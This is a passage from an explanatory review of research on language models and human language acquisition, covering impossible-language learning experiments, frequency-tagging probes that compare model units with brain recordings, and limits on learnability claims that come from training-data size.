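*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) compared nine languages with six altered versions of each. The real language was easier in only 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give (*p* = 0.892). It was easier in only 2 of 9 comparisons with full reversal and 2 of 9 with a version that swapped the first and third words, but in 24 of the other 36. Swapping two words leaves most of a sentence intact, so a large gap was unlikely for that version.

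Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that their different corpus, training settings and method of splitting text into tokens could have changed the outcome, but they argue that a real learning bias should not disappear with such details. This is a fair objection to any claim that GPT-2 has a strong preference for human languages. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) shows the same instability in the opposite direction, reporting a large gap between reversed and normal text where Kallini and colleagues had found only a small one. GPT-2 small's final loss was 1.81 on reversed text and 0.83 on normal text, with a single run per language.

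Perplexity is higher on the altered corpora than on the matching controls, but the gap is smaller for larger models. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with up to 14 billion parameters on the altered corpora. The table shows the gaps.

| Change, after Jia and colleagues | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
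| Shuffled by a fixed rule | 58.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Shuffled at random | 83.9% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| Partly reversed | 9.9% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Marker four words after the verb | 32.9% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 1.2% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that large models rely less on grammar and more on meaning, and that their results support Chomsky's side. The equation above offers a simpler explanation. Within each model family, the gap shrinks with model size for every change that a learner can undo and grows for the one it can't, as we would expect of any learner that improves. These models had also learned ordinary language before the experiment began, so the results show that they can adapt to a rearranged language, but not whether they could acquire it as a first language.

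### What would follow if networks learned both

*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) holds that language models are refuted as models of human language if they learn even some impossible languages as easily as English. Such a result would be a serious problem for anyone who proposes a network as a theory of how people learn, because the network should fail to learn the languages that people fail to learn. It would matter less for the claim that English grammar is learnable without built-in rules, because a network that can learn many other languages has still learned English.

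The evidence about people is also less clear than the argument suggests. Futrell and Mahowald point to a 2003 experiment by Musso and colleagues, in which adults learned an impossible version of Italian about as fast and as accurately as the real language. Bolhuis and colleagues cite the same experiment because the participants' brains responded differently to real and impossible rules, in a network that includes Broca's area, a region important for language. On this reading, the human bias appears in how the brain processes a rule, even when adults can learn it. Perplexity doesn't measure differences in processing, so researchers also need to compare networks and brains internally.

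### Sentence rhythms in networks and brains

One way to do this is to use rhythm. In Ding and colleagues' frequency tagging experiments, listeners hear one-syllable words at a steady four per second. Every two words form a phrase and every four a sentence, as in *small cats chase mice*, so phrases recur at 2 Hz (twice per second) and sentences at 1 Hz. If activity in a brain region rises and falls at 1 Hz, something in that region repeats with every sentence, even though the timing of the syllables does not mark where sentences begin.

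An, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)*, adapted this method to language models. They recorded the activity of individual units in the part of each layer that processes positions separately. A model has no clock, so they treated successive words (syllables in Chinese) as if they were a quarter of a second apart. They then computed the strength of each rhythm in a unit's activity *aₜ*:

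*strength at f = |Σ aₜ e^(−2πi f t/4)|*

The table applies this formula to four invented units over one sentence.

| The unit responds to | *small cats chase mice* | Strength at 1 Hz | Strength at 2 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the first phrase | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| The first word of each phrase | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| The first word of the sentence | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Nouns | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 2 |

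An and colleagues kept units whose rhythm was stronger than chance, as estimated from 1,000 random reorderings of their activity, and whose response clearly exceeded their response to sentences with scrambled words. All six models tested (GPT-2, Gemma, Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and GLM-4) had units that followed sentences, phrases or both. These units were most common in the early layers of the Gemma models, the middle layers of GPT-2 and the later layers of the Llama models and GLM-4. Layers with more sentence units also tended to have more phrase units, with correlations from 0.75 to 0.99.

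An and colleagues compared the models with people using recordings from electrodes inside the brains of 26 Chinese speakers. From the primary auditory cortex towards higher language areas, sites that tracked phrases became less common and sites that tracked sentences became more common. The team concludes that brains separate the two levels and models combine them. The contrast is suggestive, but the correlations (−0.17 and −0.20 in the two hemispheres) are based on only 12 brain regions. With so few, even a correlation of 0.5 would not be statistically significant, so the data don't establish that the two levels are independent.

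An and colleagues also used representational similarity analysis to compare how model units and brain electrodes responded to different structures. The average correlation was 0.51 to 0.65 for the left hemisphere, which is dominant for language, and 0.41 to 0.45 for the right. These averages include only the 100 best correlations, so even unrelated signals would produce a positive value. GPT-2 was the most similar to the brain, and the far more capable Llama 3.1 was the least. The researchers attribute this difference to Llama 3.1's training data, which contained more code and synthetic text.

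Different computations can produce similar rhythms. In the table, a unit that detects nouns has the same rhythm as one that marks the start of each phrase. Frank and Yang raised this problem for the brain experiments in 2018, and An and colleagues added the scrambled sentences in response. But scrambling the words disrupts both rhythms, so a noun detector would pass the test too. A better control would keep the rhythm of the word classes but change how the words group into phrases.

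Even a unit that follows phrases may not build them the way a brain does. Philip Resnik, in a commentary that Futrell and Mahowald discuss, compares sharks, which find prey by sensing electric fields, with dolphins, which use echoes. Futrell and Mahowald answer that dolphin scientists would still learn a lot from sharks they could examine. They would learn what hunting requires, though not how dolphins hunt.

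A mechanism found in a network can be more informative when it predicts something new about people. Baroni gives an example from the LSTM with separate long-range and short-range number units. In *The kid that the dogs near the toy like is tired*, the long-range units are already storing the number of *kid*. The network must then rely on its short-range units for *like*, and the singular *toy* interferes with them. It should therefore make more errors on *like* than on *is*, although *is* comes further from its subject. Lakretz and colleagues found this pattern in LSTMs and, more weakly, in people. The result makes a similar mechanism in people more plausible, though another mechanism could produce the same errors.

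### Learning from more text than a child hears

The models usually learn from far more words than a child does. Linzen and Baroni compare the models' training to reading whole libraries alone in a dark room, whereas children learn while perceiving the world and interacting with people. These differences affect some claims about learnability much more than others.

One successful network is enough to establish that a learner without built-in tree rules can acquire a given construction from text, so that claim still holds. Supporting the further claim that a child could acquire the construction in the same way would take networks trained on a realistic amount and kind of speech, and tests that they can't pass by using shortcuts. The 10 million words that Yang and colleagues used are roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years, but their experiments measured perplexity and word-order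 preferences, not mastery of English syntax.

The difference in the amount of data matters less in experiments that withhold the decisive examples, like those on forming questions, because longer training never supplies the missing examples. But these experiments don't fully answer the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. That argument starts from the observation that children reliably choose the hierarchical rule, whereas the networks learned it only in some runs.

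Comparisons between possible and impossible languages also remain valid, provided that the networks start untrained and receive equal amounts of text from each. A network's failure to learn is harder to interpret. If a network can't learn a construction from far more language than a child hears, children must have some advantage over it. That advantage could be an innate grammatical bias, but it could also be a more general learning bias, or the people and objects around them.
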